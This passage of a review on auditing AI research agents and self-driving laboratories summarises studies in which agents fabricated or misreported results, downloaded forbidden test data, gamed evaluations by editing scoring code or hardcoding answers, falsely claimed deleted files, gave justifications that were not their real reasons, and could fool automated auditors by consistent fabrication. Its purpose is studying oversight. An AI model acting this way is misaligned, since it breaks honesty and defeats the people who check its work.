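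Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that the individual labels are uncertain and that their findings rest on overall shares. An error rate of 15–20% is tolerable for describing how a team works, but it is much too high when the head of a laboratory wants to know whether a particular person authorised the step that destroyed a sample. The audit is a good way to find the relevant messages in the transcripts, but somebody still has to read them. Outsiders would have trouble doing so because the team has published only a cleaned-up excerpt of the audit data from one session, and access to the rest depends on the facility's security policy.

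### Auditing with the paper alone

Most readers of a scientific result see the paper and perhaps the code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests how much an auditor can learn from these, using two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up.

They first gave the systems an invented puzzle in which 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data were deliberately wrong, so a sound method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

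The team then assembled projects with and without four kinds of flaw, such as training a model on the test data, and asked an AI model to find the flawed ones. Half of the projects had the flaw in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The AI model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

That is a strong argument for keeping the logs, but the auditor is still unreliable. Even with everything available, it flagged 30% of the sound projects and missed 22% of the flawed ones. If a laboratory audited 1,000 projects and 100 were flawed, the auditor would flag about 78 of the flawed projects and about 270 of the sound ones. Only 22% of the projects it flagged would be flawed. The model that Luo and colleagues used dates from 2025 and current ones would probably do better, but any laboratory that uses an automated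 auditor should calculate this percentage for itself before acting on the results.

### DiscoveryAgent's auditors

A more recent test had much better results. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for computational research that saves its full state after every step. Separate audit agents can search these states, trace a claim to the analysis behind it or rerun the analysis.

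To test the auditors, the team took 50 claims that DiscoveryAgent had made about its own research and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. It did the same for two other research systems. The auditors had to find the altered claims by checking the claims against the records. The team scored the auditors with F1, the measure that AutoLabs's developers used, where a perfect score is 1. The best auditor scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records. When it had only the report, its score fell to 0.268. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

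The way a system organised its records also affected what audits found, so a laboratory can keep everything and still be unable to find what it needs. In one of the other systems, an altered claim had raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught it. The true value was in the records, but the relevant summary only pointed to the file containing it. In the third system, all three audits missed that somebody had removed a warning about using the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across several experiments.

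Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors deliberately inserted into a paper. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had an audit agent and the full records. Those with the agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that scientists found 14 times as many valid errors with the auditors. But the four people without the agent found only one error between them, and if they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. The direction of the result is believable, but with only four people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

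The team's most convincing evidence comes from a run in which DiscoveryAgent broke its instructions. It had been told not to obtain the test data for a task on predicting the effects of protein mutations, but it downloaded the data anyway. An audit agent discovered this and identified the round in which it happened. The team went back to the saved state at the end of the fifth round, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the rest. Its later audits found no further access to the test data.

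### Papers that contradict their logs

In both of those tests, researchers had chosen or inserted most of the flaws. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined what current agents do without such interference. They gave nine agents 15 open problems in computational science, each from a scientist who had worked on the subject. The agents had to run the experiments and submit a paper with its code and logs. The instructions required the numbers in the paper to trace to entries in the logs.

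None of the 135 submissions met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often, the paper reported work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Only three agents passed the check: GPT-6 Astra in 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four.

In this study, 84% of papers failed the integrity check. That is an upper limit on how many had results that did not trace to the logs, because the check also covers other faults, such as a mismatch between the paper and the code, and a paper fails if it breaks any one condition. Luthra and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they summarise the study as finding that most of the papers reported untraceable results. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model that did best. Lee and colleagues had it grade each paper four times, which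 reduces random errors but would not remove any bias towards its own style of work.

Even so, the study is useful evidence about records, because the agents' logs were good enough to reveal the problems in their papers. Someone who read only the papers would have been much less likely to notice them, since the agents readily produced work that looked like real research.

Checking that a number appears in the log is not enough either. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of the same submissions, concerns numbers that the agents misattributed. If an agent reports the yield from well B3 as the yield from well B4, a search of the log will find the number even though the claim is false.

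An auditor also depends on the log being accurate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that an agent could deceive an automated auditor by fabricating its results consistently. If the paper, the code and the data all contain the same invented number, the auditor has no contradiction to find. In a laboratory, the best protection is to have the instrument write its results where the agent cannot change them.

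### Keeping the agent away from the score

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, applied that principle to research done entirely on computers. They asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for scientific tasks. In a pilot study, the agents had the original code and data and reported their own scores. In 5 of the 12 tasks, an agent gamed the evaluation. Agents tested models on a favourable part of the data, used information from the test set, changed how the software calculated the score, or wrote the final answers into the code. Some claimed that files had been accidentally deleted, which hid their failures.

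For the main study, the team split the work among three agents. One improved the model but could not see the test data, another ran the finished model on that data, and a third read the whole record of the work to look for cheating. The third agent, the auditor, flagged none of the runs. To check its judgment, the team had agents built on models from three companies re-examine half of the runs, and they agreed with it. The auditors also caught every known case of cheating from the pilot.

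Separation may not account for all of the improvement, because Zhong and colleagues also repaired unclear splits between training and test data and had people verify each task before an agent started. Some of the gaming in the pilot may have come from ambiguous instructions. The study also tests prevention more than detection, because an agent that cannot reach the test data has fewer ways to cheat, so an auditor has less to find.

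At Carnegie Mellon, the agent that ran the dose-response experiment also judged whether its curve was good enough. Without much trouble, a laboratory could have separate software make that judgement, using a quality rule that the agent cannot edit.

### What ordinary instrument files preserve

Few laboratories have full transcripts, but nearly all have years of saved instrument files. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of an instrument's history these files contain. They used about 118,000 time-stamped atomic force microscopy records from 2023 to 2026.

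They could reconstruct a good deal from the records. They split them into 1,223 sessions, separated by gaps of an hour or more, and used changes in calibration values to identify about 360 periods in which the probe and its settings had stayed roughly the same. The order of the measurements also showed habits, such as zooming in and out around a feature before moving to a new spot.

In sessions that people seemed to be running, retries took up 32% of measuring time, more than any other activity. A retry is the team's term for measuring the same area again with different settings. Each retry means that somebody judged the previous image inadequate, but the files do not contain the reason.

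Several other things were missing:

- The files did not record unsaved adjustments or many failed operations.
- About 80% of the records had no information that identified the material in the sample.
- There was no record of when somebody changed the probe, so a new probe much like the old one left no sign.
- The files did not state whether a person, a script or an agent had been in control.

Kalinin and colleagues had to infer who was in control, so they classified a session as automated if its measurements came at very regular intervals and the settings rarely changed. This method is reasonable for old scripts, but it could easily mislead an investigator about a modern agent. An agent that stops to interpret each image and then changes a setting may work at irregular intervals, just as a person does. Half of the recorded measuring time fell outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so nobody can assume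 that a witness was present.

Analysis can't recover information that nobody saved, so Kalinin and colleagues want future instruments to record who or what controlled each action, and to log rejected and failed actions as well as successful ones. For an AI agent, they would also record the goal, the evidence it had, the alternatives it considered, its uncertainty, the action it chose, and whether a person overrode it. They would ask people to explain only important choices, such as why they stopped an experiment. This is sensible, because people wouldn't keep explaining every small adjustment.

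### Reasons that are not the real ones

An agent's stated reason may not be the real one, so a record of its reasons is harder to trust than a record of temperatures.

Luo and colleagues asked a system called Agent Laboratory to choose four of 20 sets of test data and to justify the choice by the data's characteristics. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list, although the team shuffled the list each time. The order of the list was clearly a large part of the real explanation, whatever justification the system wrote. An investigator could not have known this from the log of a single run.

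The team found this by changing the order and observing the effect. They used the same approach to learn how the systems choose which experiment to report. They prepared sets of five candidates and ranked them by their performance in training and validation. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate when the test scores agreed with this ranking, but chose it 49% of the time when the team reversed the test scores. It was therefore selecting on the test results, which makes a method look better than it is.

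A laboratory that needs to know why an agent made a particular choice can replay the decision with one piece of evidence changed, much as the Toronto team replayed its campaign with different budgets. This requires the same version of the model and a saved copy of everything the agent could see at the time. Replays vary from one run to the next, so the laboratory would need many of them. Even then, they would show what usually influences the agent, which may not be what influenced the original choice.

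An institution can judge whether an agent exceeded its limits without knowing the real reason for the agent's action. The reason matters more when the institution wants to prevent a repeat, or when a scientist has to defend the agent's choice in a paper.

### Steps that no system recorded

Even a perfect transcript covers only what passes through the system that records it. At Brookhaven, the ordinary control program stayed open throughout the sessions so that people could still type commands directly, and they could also stop the motors by hand. Those options help safety, but an audit of the agents' messages could easily miss what someone did with them, and it would also miss conversations in the corridor.

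The hand filtering in the Toronto campaign left the same kind of gap. Luo and colleagues similarly warn that their methods may not find misconduct that never appears in the logs.

An investigator can sometimes detect a missing step by comparing records from different sources. If the motor's position log shows a movement that no agent commanded, somebody else must have moved it. A door log or the weight of a reagent bottle may help in the same way. But a laboratory has to decide in advance which of these records to keep, and constant recording of staff has drawbacks. Such recording makes most sense for steps that could ruin a sample or hurt someone. For other steps, a short signed note from the person who prepared the plate would be far better than no record.

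### Linking each claim to its evidence

Queen and colleagues propose organising the record around a laboratory's claims. They argue that every claim should be traceable to the analyses that support it, and that others should be able to reproduce each result and challenge the assumptions behind it.

One claim from Toronto is that potassium permanganate gave the best yield. A record of this kind would link that claim to the permanganate wells and to the lower-yielding wells they were compared with. It would also link each well to its injection, the raw measurement, the calculation that turned the measurement into a yield, and the approval under which the agent made the injection. PROV already has the vocabulary for most of these links.

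Linking each claim to its evidence would catch several of the faults the studies found. A number the agent had invented would have nothing to link to. A yield from the wrong well would be easier to spot, because the link would lead to that well. If the record also included evidence against each claim, a reader could see that several of the middle-ranked oxidants were too close to rank.

It would take work to maintain, however, and an agent could link a claim to evidence that does not support it. Software can confirm that the link leads to a real file, but somebody still has to judge whether the file supports the claim. For example, the 0.01 mm setting was genuine evidence, but an agent could easily have linked it to the false claim that the instrument was moving in 0.01 mm steps.

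### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known argument over a self-driving laboratory was about how its software judged results. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days of continuous work. Software decided whether each synthesis had succeeded by comparing how the product scattered X-rays with the pattern expected from the target compound.

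Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the products one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They counted 43 claimed successes, two more than the headline figure. Their main objection was that the predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed position in the crystal, while in real materials different elements often share positions, which is known as disorder. They thought about two-thirds of the supposed new compounds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. They also argued that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable enough for this work.

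The A-Lab's team replied that it had set out to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully. *Nature* later published a correction to the paper.

The A-Lab's critics disputed what had come out of the furnace. They did not claim that the robots had mixed the wrong powders or that the furnaces had run at the wrong temperature, so better logging of the robots would not have prevented the dispute. The critics could make their case because the A-Lab's team had published the X-ray patterns.
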